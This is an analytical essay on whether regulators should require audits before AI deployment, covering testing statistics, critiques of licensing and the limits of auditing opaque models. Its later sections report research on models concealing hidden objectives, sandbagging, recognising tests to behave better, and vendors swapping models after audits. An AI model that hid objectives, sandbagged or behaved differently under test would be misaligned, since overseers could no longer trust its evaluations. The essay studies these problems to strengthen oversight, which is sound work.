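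The targeted audit almost eliminated the approval gap and raised the forecast error by about 10%. The regulator's simple model raised the error by 22% but still cut the gap from 4.55 points to 1.0. (The paper's introduction gives 1.0 point as the size of the reduction, but its results show that 1.0 is the gap that remained.) The simple model did slightly better on another measure of fairness, the difference in average forecasts between the groups, which was 3.5 points compared with 4.0 under the targeted audit.

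In the recession experiment, the unaudited complex model was slightly worse for the regulator than the simple model the regulator would have designed itself. This counts against allowing complex models without an audit. With either kind of audit, the complex model was better for the regulator than the simple one, and targeting the audit made little difference.

The experiments may exaggerate how much simplicity reduces accuracy. A linear model with all 518 variables had an error of 0.0959, barely worse than the complex model's 0.0934. So the simple models lost accuracy mostly because they dropped variables, rather than because they used a simple formula. Blattner and colleagues found a similar pattern when they allowed ten or twenty variables. A supervisor with a computer could check even a long linear formula fairly easily. The evidence is therefore stronger against very short models than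 against Rudin's proposal to ban black boxes where an interpretable model performs as well.

The theory also assumes that the regulator knows the population the lender serves, knows what it and the lender disagree about, and receives an accurate description of the model. A real supervisor would need the model's outputs on representative cases and staff who can run the regressions. The theory is therefore an argument about what an audit should examine. It is compatible with the audit condition, but counts against a version that requires full transparency.

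A supervisor could also choose particular people for the model to score. Gillis and colleagues compare this kind of stress test to examining a few rows of a spreadsheet, where each row is one applicant, and the regression approach to examining a few columns, such as past default. They suggest that rows may be easier to use, and may work better when the regulator can give examples of people it is worried about but can't reduce the worry to a few variables.

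### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of cases and a supervisor tests it on *n* independent cases. The chance that it passes every test is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it passes them all, the supervisor can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate for which this chance is below 5%. The highest rate the supervisor can't rule out satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

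This is good enough for many requirements. A supervisor can confirm that the triage model meets the 95% requirement for heart attacks by testing it on only about 60 heart attack cases, provided it misses none. But *n* counts only the relevant cases. If a test of 10,000 patients includes 200 heart attacks and the model catches them all, it might still miss up to 1.5% of heart attacks.

Rare failures are much harder to rule out. If a law tolerated at most one fatal overdose per million uses of a model that sets the dose on a drug pump, the supervisor would need three million tests without one. If the true rate were one in a million, 10,000 tests would have a 99% chance of finding no fatal overdose, and a million tests would still have a 37% chance. At that rate, hospitals that used the model ten million times a year would kill about ten patients a year.

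Such a demanding test would also reject good models. To have a 95% chance of completing three million cases without an overdose, a model would need a true failure rate of about one in 58 million. The supervisor could allow one overdose, but the upper bound would then rise to about 4.7/*n*, so the test would need about 4.7 million cases.

A computer can run three million cases quickly, but finding three million independent cases with known right answers is hard. A hospital that treats 100,000 emergency patients a year would take thirty years to collect them. Copying the same patients with small changes doesn't help much, because the copies aren't independent. Simulated patients help only if they resemble real ones.

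Here, understanding the mechanism can provide proof that testing can't. If the dosing model were a short formula, an inspector could prove that no combination of inputs produces a dose above the safe limit. An engineer could get the same protection without understanding the model, by building a pump that can't exceed that limit. So a supervisor worried about rare disasters needs evidence beyond a clean test record, but doesn't always need an interpretable model. Such a limit is harder to build for a system whose dangerous outputs nobody can define in advance.

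### When use differs from the test

The 3/*n* bound applies only if the test cases come from the same population as the cases in real use. Suppose a model fails on 1% of patients with a rare condition, and one test patient in 10,000 has it. The condition adds one failure per million patients, which even a very large test could miss. At a specialist hospital where 5% of patients have the condition, it adds one failure per 2,000 patients, or 500 times as many.

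More generally, if no kind of patient is more than *k* times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use can be at most *k* times the rate in the test. In this example *k* is 500. If some kind of patient never appeared in the test, *k* has no limit and the test gives no guarantee. Reweighting the old cases also fails if the illness itself changes, for instance when a new virus makes a mild fever more dangerous.

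Blattner and colleagues' reassuring result about different populations doesn't remove this problem, because they assume that the firm knows the true average outcome for every kind of patient and set aside the errors that come from having few examples of some kinds. A vendor with three examples of a rare condition could easily get its forecasts wrong, however flexible its model is.

Updates cause a similar difficulty. A clean record applies only to the version the supervisor tested, and the vendor may change the model a month later. Strictly speaking, *n* then resets to zero, though a supervisor might reasonably give some credit for the old results after a minor change. Caputo's proposed rule for material changes would require someone to decide which updates are minor, and test scores alone may not be enough to decide that.

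A model that behaves differently when tested is a more serious problem. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected laboratory conditions and reduced emissions only there, so more laboratory tests would have produced more clean results. If an AI system can tell a test from real use, its failures in testing are no longer a sample of its failures in use, and running more tests doesn't tighten the bound on failures after deployment. The supervisor would have to make its tests indistinguishable from real use, examine the system's inner workings, or monitor what the system does once people rely on it.

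*Regulating Black-Box Medicine* proposes a version of the last option for medical algorithms. The US Food and Drug Administration would require developers to disclose information about their algorithms, and healthcare providers and insurers would then help to evaluate them in use. This monitoring would draw on real patients and could cover far more cases than a test before sale. But patients would suffer any failures that it uncovered. It would also miss failures that nobody recognised, such as a death that a hospital blamed on the illness when the model had set the wrong dose.

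## The case against making deployment wait for regulators

A licence based on test results still makes a vendor wait for a decision, and some critics object to any wait. They would let developers deploy AI without permission and hold them responsible for what happens. Most of these critics are thinking of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, so their arguments don't all apply to a hospital's triage tool. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) opposes approval before release for frontier models, but accepts that governments can and already do regulate the use of AI in medical diagnosis, hiring and lending.

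### Whether anyone could run the system

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, examine proposals including licensing and auditing. They ask whether experts agree on methods for doing what each rule demands (technical feasibility) and whether the executive branch has the capacity to develop the rule and carry it out (institutional feasibility). They point out that a compulsory government review of audits before deployment can work as a licence. Their objections to both licensing and auditing therefore apply to the audit condition.

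A licensing authority has to set its standards in advance, which is easiest when it knows how people will use the product. Crash tests imitate common accidents, but a general-purpose model has no particular task, so it's hard to decide what to test. Carpenter (2024) finds a similar difficulty in applying drug-style approval to frontier models, because regulators would struggle to define the product and nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms. Guha and colleagues also worry that a law covering only the largest models would miss smaller ones as they catch up, while a broader law could swamp the authority with applications. Hugging Face, a public repository, held more than 120,000 models when they wrote.

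Audits need agreed standards too. New York City passed a law requiring bias audits of AI hiring tools, but twice postponed enforcement because so many people asked what the audits had to include. Even with clear standards, auditors may be inconsistent. Guha and colleagues cite a study in which health inspectors who saw identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time about whether to cite a major violation, though training and peer review made them more consistent. Companies can also control what auditors see. HireVue, which sells hiring software, announced that its product had passed a civil rights audit. But the company appears to have severely limited the audit's scope, and it let outsiders read the report only if they signed a confidentiality agreement.

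These are good reasons to write the standards before imposing the rule. They count for less with a triage model, because its use is known and a law could state how accurate it must be. Guha and colleagues themselves recommend independent auditors, overseen by a public body like the one that inspects the auditors of US company accounts.

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, a 2023 essay for AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that malicious developers would ignore a licensing law, and that catching them would take ever more surveillance as training gets cheaper. Their example is Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, which its developers trained on 384 chips for 60 days. That much computing would cost roughly $800,000 at the cheapest rental price they found. They thought licensing could delay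 such developers by a few years at most.

By 2026, they thought it could gain only a few months. Their paper *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that to keep dangerous capabilities scarce, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download, and even paid access to the companies' own models. They also object to placing the burden on companies that make a tool instead of on the people who misuse it.

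This argument is strong against relying on licences to stop criminals, but much weaker against the audit condition for hospitals, because a hospital can't easily hide the software its nurses use every day. Koonin warns that a developer could move abroad to escape a supervisor, but a triage vendor that moved would still need permission to sell to the hospital. When the triage model gives a wrong score, the fault lies with the product rather than with a third party misusing it, so it is reasonable to put the burden on the vendor.

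### Benefits lost during delay

Koonin argues that restraining AI development would mean forgoing better cancer diagnostics, faster drug development and higher crop yields. Delaying deployment similarly deprives people of benefits during the wait. If a triage model would save lives, patients it could have saved will die while regulators review it.

Some models would cause deaths, though. Suppose vendors submit ten triage models, each for a different group of hospitals. Nine would save ten patients a year each, and one would kill ten a year. Without an audit, the hospitals would take three years to notice the bad model, so an audit that catches it saves 30 patients. But 90 patients die for every year the audit delays the nine good models. The audit therefore saves more lives than the delay loses if it takes less than four months. If the hospitals would notice the fault after six months, the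 audit saves only five patients and has to finish within about three weeks.

So the objection is strong when audits are slow or when faults show up quickly in use. It is weaker for faults that nobody would notice, such as longer waits for one group of patients. A supervisor could reduce the loss from delay by allowing a limited trial while it gathers evidence. Guha and colleagues favour trying such "regulatory sandboxes" before introducing a licensing system, and report that sandboxes encouraged innovation in financial technology.

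### Market power

Much of an audit's cost doesn't depend on how many customers the vendor has. If an audit costs €500,000, a company that supplies 500 hospitals pays €1,000 per hospital, while a start-up that supplies five pays €100,000 per hospital. Guha and colleagues fear that licensing would entrench the largest AI companies in this way. They draw a comparison with the pharmaceutical industry, where one study put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.14 billion. But that figure covers all research and development, so it is weak evidence of how much approval itself adds.

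Kapoor and Narayanan think concentration would also make AI less safe. If thousands of applications run on one model, a security flaw in that model affects them all. If every employer uses the same screening tool, an applicant rejected by one employer may be rejected by all of them.

The argument that licensing protects incumbents is hard to reconcile with their claim that it is unenforceable, since a licence that everyone can ignore protects no incumbent. Both could be partly true if small, law-abiding companies gave up while others evaded the rule.

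A legislature can reduce the effect by charging small vendors less, paying for their audits or starting with the largest companies, as Malgieri and Pasquale propose. A credible audit might even help a start-up, because hospitals have little other reason to trust an unknown vendor. Liability can favour large companies too, since they can more easily survive a lawsuit.

### Capture of the regulator

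Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Kapoor and Narayanan described the lobbying for AI licences as an example. Brookings recounts in *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for an agency to license the most capable systems, and that Microsoft's president made a similar request. Guha and colleagues describe how Pymetrics, a company that sold AI hiring tools, created its own audit software and then worked with a political strategy firm to get New York's hiring law passed.

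A government that approves products can also use that power for its own ends. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration could extract concessions from AI companies that need its approval to earn revenue. It points to China, where a light registration requirement for algorithms turned into a licensing system once officials began withholding approval from models that didn't reflect "core socialist values".

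However, capture doesn't require a licensing law. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government up to thirty days' access to new models before release. Koonin notes that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. A month before the order, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the administration had no authority to impose pre-release vetting. Yet according to *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, within weeks of the order the government used the voluntary system to shape the release terms of two of the most powerful models. In July, a researcher at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, contributed to a TechCrunch article about how little the public knew about how officials cleared models for release.

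Companies also try to influence weaker laws. Anthropic circulated a draft bill to lawmakers, and Hashim (2026) criticised it in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* for arguably making it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

A statute with published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would probably restrain officials better than an informal arrangement does. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Still, lobbyists have more to gain from influencing the power to close a market than the power to issue a fine, so the audit condition would need these safeguards more than ordinary enforcement does.

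### Starving the supervisor

Guha and colleagues say that no US agency is well placed or has the resources to audit AI. Under the audit condition, a legislature could therefore block AI deployment by cutting the regulator's budget, without voting for a ban.

Halving a supervisor's budget could more than double the wait for an audit. Suppose a supervisor receives 40 applications a year and can complete 12 audits. After a year, 28 applications are waiting, and the next applicant faces a delay of two years and four months. If the legislature halves the budget and the supervisor completes only six audits, 34 applications are waiting after a year and the delay is five years and eight months. In both cases the queue keeps growing, but the government can still truthfully say that triage models are legal.

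Legislatures use budgets this way. Congress once let the Federal Trade Commission's funding lapse after a dispute over the agency's attempt to regulate advertising to children. Lawmakers wanted less regulation, and withholding money from an enforcement agency was a good way to get it. Under the audit condition, people who wanted less AI could use the same tactic.

Hidden policy is therefore a danger under both systems, but they differ in who has a reason to defend the supervisor's budget. Companies often gain when an enforcement agency is weak. If they couldn't sell anything until the supervisor had done its work, they would lobby for it to have enough staff. They would also press it to approve products quickly, which is a risk. A budget cut would do less damage if the supervisor could keep application fees, or if accredited private auditors did some of the work. A legislature could also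 postpone the rule until the supervisor is ready, although this would give opponents a reason to keep the supervisor unready.

### What critics would do instead

Critics of requiring permission before deployment propose several other protections. Guha and colleagues favour incident reporting, in which companies and users tell the government when an AI system causes harm. Aviation and medicines regulators already use incident reporting, which requires less expertise than auditing. Koonin would require frontier developers to keep records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to let a government body inspect those records in confidence. That body could order changes before a problem became a crisis. Koonin's proposal comes close to the looser reading of the audit condition, except that a developer could release its model before anyone had checked the records.

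Reporting rules still need enforcement. Guha and colleagues cite a study in which almost 55% of the clinical trials sampled broke federal rules on reporting results. Late reports could incur fines of thousands of dollars a day, but officials had avoided punishing anyone.

Guha and colleagues would also rely on existing law for each sector. At least eight US agencies already have some authority over AI, and they know more about medicine, lending or employment than a new AI agency would.

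In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan make resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, their main approach to catastrophic risks. Societies responded to computer worms with better software, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, without restricting access to computers. Governments could guard against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA, whether or not the buyer had used AI. Similarly, a hospital could have a nurse recheck every patient who has waited half an hour, which would catch some mistakes whichever triage model the hospital used.

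But resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government isn't known for doing these things well. A weak state would therefore struggle with their alternative as well as with audits.

### Harms that liability does not deter

Liability makes developers pay for harm they cause, so it gives them a reason to be careful even if no regulator understands their systems. Suppose a safety check costs a developer €2 million and lowers the chance of a €100 million harm from 5% to 1%. The check reduces the expected harm by €4 million, so a developer that expects to pay for all the harm will do it without being told to.

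As with fines, the incentive is weaker if harm goes undetected. If victims can prove only a quarter of the harm, the check saves the vendor €1 million in expected damages, which is less than it costs. Guha and colleagues describe a similar problem in US employment law, where a rejected applicant may have to show that the employer could have used a less discriminatory method. That is very difficult if the vendor keeps its algorithm secret. Courts could shift the burden of proof to the vendor, but somebody would still have to suspect harm before suing.

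Liability also fails when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay. If the vendor in the example has only €20 million, it can lose no more than that, so the check saves it just €800,000. A law could require insurance, but an insurer would want to inspect the model first and could refuse to cover it. The vendor would then need permission from an insurer instead of a supervisor. For the largest risks from frontier models, insurers would also face Carpenter's problem that nobody knows the probabilities.

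The threat of damages may deter developers from causing even harms that money can't repair, but once thousands of people have downloaded a model, a court can't recall it. Approval before release has a clear advantage for such models, if the regulator can recognise the danger.

Lawmakers can give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm, and also let the government block unsafe models. Senate negotiators want both, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Even together, these measures could take effect too late if they applied only at release. In their letter, ARI and its allies complain that companies have not been fully open about losing control of models they had not yet released. An audit condition would cover those models only if the law counted a company's internal use as deployment.

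## Can opaque models be audited?

Requiring a vendor to wait for an audit is worthwhile only if the audit can find faults. With an opaque model, that depends first on what the vendor has to show the auditor.

### What each kind of access reveals

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and observe outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input), and train the model further. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. A vendor could grant one kind and refuse the others.

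An auditor with black-box access can find out whether the triage model treats men and women with the same symptoms differently. The auditor can invent a thousand pairs of patients who differ only in whether the nurse's note mentions a man or a woman, then compare the scores. But the auditor can't rule out that some unusual combination of inputs produces a dangerous score. Age, pulse, blood pressure and temperature alone make more than 100 million combinations. A computer could run them all, but nobody has the right answers to compare them with, and the nurse's note makes the possibilities practically endless. Asking a language model to explain its decisions doesn't help much either, because its explanations tend not to match its actual reasoning, as Casper and colleagues point out.

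White-box access makes the search for dangerous inputs much more efficient. An auditor with the weights can calculate how a small change to each input would change the score given to the model's output. A program can then keep making the changes that worsen the score, instead of guessing.

Activations can also help show what information a model doesn't use. Casper and colleagues describe a chatbot that might flatter its users by echoing their politics. An auditor with black-box access can only collect conversations and look for flattery. An auditor with access to the activations can also train a simple classifier on them to tell whether the user sounded conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the chatbot probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics, although a better classifier might have succeeded. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain that information,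 but the chatbot may not use it.

White-box access can also expose false safety claims. Developers sometimes train a model to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models that had supposedly unlearned facts useful for cyberattacks, and found that most of the methods tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An auditor who only asked such a model questions could easily conclude that the knowledge was gone.

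A model's weights don't reveal how it was trained. An auditor who suspects that a triage model predicts the cost of treatment instead of illness has to see the training records. Those records can also show that the vendor trained the model mostly on young patients, but the auditor has to test the model itself to find out whether it misjudges older ones.

When Google lobbied the EU over the draft AI Act in 2021, it claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as comparing inputs with outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google was partly right about neural networks, because their code can be short and generic while nearly everything they have learned is in the weights. But that is a reason to give auditors access to the weights and the training data as well. A developer could let auditors run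 their analyses on its own servers, so they wouldn't need to take the weights away.

### A model that changes after the audit

A black-box audit is especially weak if the vendor can alter the model afterward. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) study a company that manipulates an audit by showing the auditor a fair model and then switching to a more accurate but less fair one. The company has to keep the answers it gave during the audit, because the auditor could repeat the questions and detect the switch. It can change any other answer, as long as the new model is of the type it declared to the auditor, such as a decision tree.

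How much the company can change depends on the model's capacity, which is roughly the variety of answers that a type of model can produce. Suppose somebody randomly assigns a yes or a no to each of a thousand patients. Only a type of model with high capacity can reproduce the whole list. Godinot and colleagues define capacity more formally as the largest number of cases a model can fit exactly while still predicting new cases well.

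If a model has low capacity, an auditor who chooses questions well can leave the company almost no freedom to change it. For example, a model might mark patients as urgent if their temperature reaches some cut-off between 35.0 and 42.0 degrees. The auditor asks about a temperature in the middle, then about the middle of whichever half must contain the cut-off, and so on. After seven questions, the auditor knows the cut-off to a tenth of a degree, and the company can't change it without contradicting an earlier answer. Seven randomly chosen temperatures would usually leave several possible cut-offs.

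If a model has very high capacity, choosing questions cleverly doesn't help the auditor. Suppose there are 10,000 possible patients in each of two groups, and the auditor checks 1,000 from each. The model marks 30% of both samples as urgent, so it looks fair. The company then switches to a model that gives the same answers for those 2,000 patients, but marks everyone else in one group, whichever the company chooses, as urgent and nobody else in the other. The rates are now 93% and 3%, a gap of 90 percentage points.

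More generally, if the auditor checks a fraction *a* of one group and *b* of the other, the possible gaps after a switch cover a range of

2 − *a* − *b*

In the example this is 1.8, from −90 to +90 points. The range depends on how many patients the auditor checks, but not on which ones, because the auditor can't infer the model's answer for one patient from its answer for another, so no strategy can beat random sampling here. Godinot and colleagues prove that this also holds if the model can reproduce any list of answers with a limited number of errors. In their experiments on common types of model for tabular data, those with more capacity left more room for manipulation.

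This is a worst case. A hospital would soon notice a model that marked nearly everyone in one group as urgent, and the theorem isn't evidence that vendors swap models. Random sampling is also still useful. In the example, it would let the auditor measure the gap in the original model to within about four percentage points.

Godinot and colleagues hope their results will persuade people that regulators need more than black-box access. Stopping this particular trick requires only modest access, though. A supervisor could record a digital fingerprint of the model file and check that the hospital is running the same file. It could also test the model on a fresh random sample of patients after deployment, without telling the vendor which ones.

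### Searching for a hidden objective

An audit is harder when the auditor doesn't know what fault to look for. Anthropic staged such an audit for its 2025 paper *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. Its researchers gave a version of its Claude Haiku 3.5 model an objective and trained it to conceal this under questioning. The objective was reward hacking, or getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. It led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. An auditor had to work out what the habits had in common.

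*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. This is encouraging, but access to the training data can make the exercise easier. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that some tools for examining the model's internals had helped auditors succeed in earlier versions of the exercise by letting them trace the model's odd habits to the training data that caused them. A supervisor may not have that data, and a real model's fault may not come from any particular set of documents.

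People who know which behaviour was planted in a test model can't be tested on finding it again, so researchers have built automated auditors. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel. This auditor found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a more demanding test by planting 14 behaviours, including flattery and a secret loyalty to one country's interests, in 56 versions of an open language model. They trained some versions on documents that described the behaviour and others on examples of it, then trained all of them not to confess. An automated investigator examined each version 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the behaviour each time, and Sheshadri and colleagues counted a success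 if any guess was right. This rule is generous, because a supervisor who accused a vendor of ten faults and was right about one would soon lose credibility.

The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary chat and 58.0% with its best tool. The tool used a second model to write many varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. This counts as black-box access, but an ordinary chat window doesn't allow it. A law that guaranteed auditors black-box access would need to specify what kinds of input they may send.

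White-box tools helped less. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models to audit and made almost no difference on some others. On models with the strongest training against confession, they lowered success by three or four percentage points. This doesn't contradict Casper and colleagues, because an auditor with white-box access can always use only black-box methods. The investigator seems to have wasted effort on noisy results. For example, a tool meant to make models more honest often made them admit to faults they didn't have, and success fell to 22.3%.

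Some behaviours were easy to find only with the right tool. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this through chat, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when another tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the users it wrote said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed up this clue and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

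The models that were hardest to audit had learned their behaviours from examples and had the strongest training against confessing them. The investigator found these behaviours only 22.2% of the time on average, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model, so a stronger one would probably do better. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop by accident.

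Audits do even worse when a model deliberately performs badly on tests, known as sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team build models that imitated weaker ones, while another team tried to tell which models were sandbagging. Under time pressure, the auditors classified one of the five models correctly, or two when they could also train the models. Random guessing would have done slightly better on average, although five models are too few to say much about the auditors' skill.

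However, training on a single correct demonstration was enough to restore the full ability of every sandbagging model. A supervisor worried about a dangerous capability could therefore train the model first and test it afterward, without deciding whether it was holding back. The supervisor would need permission to train the model and a correct answer to show it, and Taylor and colleagues note that good demonstrations may not exist for open-ended tasks.

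Models that sabotage openly are easier to catch. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's auditing methods on three models trained to sabotage the company openly and two harmless ones. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the harmless models. But a company that wants to deceive a regulator is unlikely to make the fault obvious. Cryptographic results also show that a developer could in principle plant behaviour in some models that no practical inspection would find, even with full access.

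### Translating a model's activity into text

White-box tools have improved since the early hidden-objective games. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a way to turn a language model's activations into ordinary sentences. One copy of the model receives an activation, *h*, and writes a description of it. Another copy sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation, producing *ĥ*. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original, because a description that allows a good reconstruction should contain much of the same information. The measure of success is

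1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here *h̄* is the average activation, and E is the average over many activations. A score of zero means a description does no better than always guessing *h̄*, and a score of one means it is perfect. The tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so their descriptions missed between a fifth and two fifths of the variation.

In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English question in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had treated the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the questions into English but left the answers in other languages. Only someone with access to the training data could confirm what the descriptions suggested.

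Anthropic used the tool to replay the game with the chocolate recipes, this time giving an automated auditor no training data. The auditor found the hidden objective 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% when it had only other tools. At a 12% success rate, an auditor would need about 24 independent attempts for a 95% chance of finding the objective at least once, and at 3% it would need about 99. It would still have to work out which of its answers was right, although Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking a suspicion is easier than coming up with the right one.

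The descriptions can also be wrong. They sometimes mention details that aren't in the text the model was reading, and errors about the model's reasoning are harder to catch because there is no text to compare them with. Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods. A supervisor should be at least as careful before using a description as evidence against a vendor. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it generates hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words) for every activation it describes. If each description were 300 tokens long, describing every step of a 10,000-token transcript would take three million tokens.

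### Models that recognise tests

Some language models can recognise tests, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. When Anthropic ran its usual safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass. When researchers suppressed this recognition by altering the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The true rate could be higher, because they suppressed it only partly, or lower, because altering activations can change a model's behaviour in other ways.

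Models don't always say when they recognise a test. Anthropic tested whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code and found signs that it recognised the test in 16% of cases, although Claude never said so. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, and below 1% in real conversations with users who had agreed to share their data.

Nobody can check these percentages directly, because they depend on descriptions that may be wrong. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the signs became less common when they rewrote the tests to be more realistic, as one would expect if the tool were measuring recognition. A supervisor could compare tests with real use in the same way to judge how much to rely on its own tests.

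Reading a model's written reasoning used to be a partial remedy for its opacity. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. Activations therefore matter more for audits, and the most capable models are also becoming harder to judge from their outputs.

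### Whether anyone can understand a whole network

A complete account of how a network works would answer many of an auditor's questions, but the largest research teams no longer make it their main aim. Lindsey's team at Anthropic spent years trying to break models down into parts and explain how the parts interact. That proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda and colleagues describe. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

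Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is more hopeful about understanding the parts of a network. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpreting neural networks. Networks are made of small computing units called neurons, and researchers had come to believe that a typical neuron mixes unrelated concepts. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in a language model, even by its most generous measure.

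Cammarata now estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have a single main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. Many neurons that seemed to mix unrelated jobs had extended their original one. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". The percentages depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included, and Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis.

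Other research supports part of this claim. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what each neuron adds to a model's output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron, for example, adds the name "John" for both the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper, so its output is consistent even though the two subjects are unrelated.

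But understanding each neuron doesn't explain a decision that involves many of them. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that one model could do almost as well with only its most active neurons. inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026). In one family, the smallest model needed 37.9% of its neurons for each token and the largest needed only 21.5%. The largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons, because it has far more of them. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

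An auditor could therefore have a good label for nearly every neuron and still not know whether the model would mislead a patient. But the labels could help the auditor decide where to look. In Shone and Dunlap's experiments, neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours that further training had added to a model. Their method compared each neuron with its counterpart in the original model, so a supervisor would need the weights of both versions.

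### From scorecards to agents

A scorecard is hardly opaque, even if the vendor keeps it secret. Suppose the triage table adds up points for five inputs, each divided into four bands. An auditor who knows the bands and can see the total can work out every number in the table with sixteen questions, one about a starting patient and fifteen that each change one of that patient's inputs.

Image classifiers are harder to audit, but they usually have a definite task with a right answer. If a model looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, a supervisor can test it on thousands of images that doctors have already diagnosed. White-box searches for dangerous inputs also work especially well on images, because a program can change a pixel's brightness by a tiny amount, which it can't do with a word. Cammarata retrained an old image model with modern improvements to its design and found that 99% to 100%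 of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, though researchers had once found almost none of that layer's neurons interpretable. If the pneumonia model relied on a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray, an auditor with full access would have a good chance of finding out.

Whether a language model can be audited depends on what the law requires the auditor to establish. An audit can measure how often a model assigns heart attack patients to the right triage category, provided the test cases resemble real ones. It can also find some hidden behaviours. It can't yet show that a model has none, and an auditor who finds nothing after a long search may have used the wrong tool. If the law required regulators to rule out hidden objectives, it would bar every current language model, including those that triage patients very accurately.

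Agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, are the hardest to audit. A harmful result may depend on a long series of actions, on other agents, or on something the agent came across. Google DeepMind's researchers acknowledged in 2025 that most existing methods for interpreting models work poorly under these conditions. *ANCHOR* (2026), which extends automated audits to agents, warns that existing automated auditors either refuse to play a malicious user or fail to get the system to do harm, and so understate catastrophic risks.

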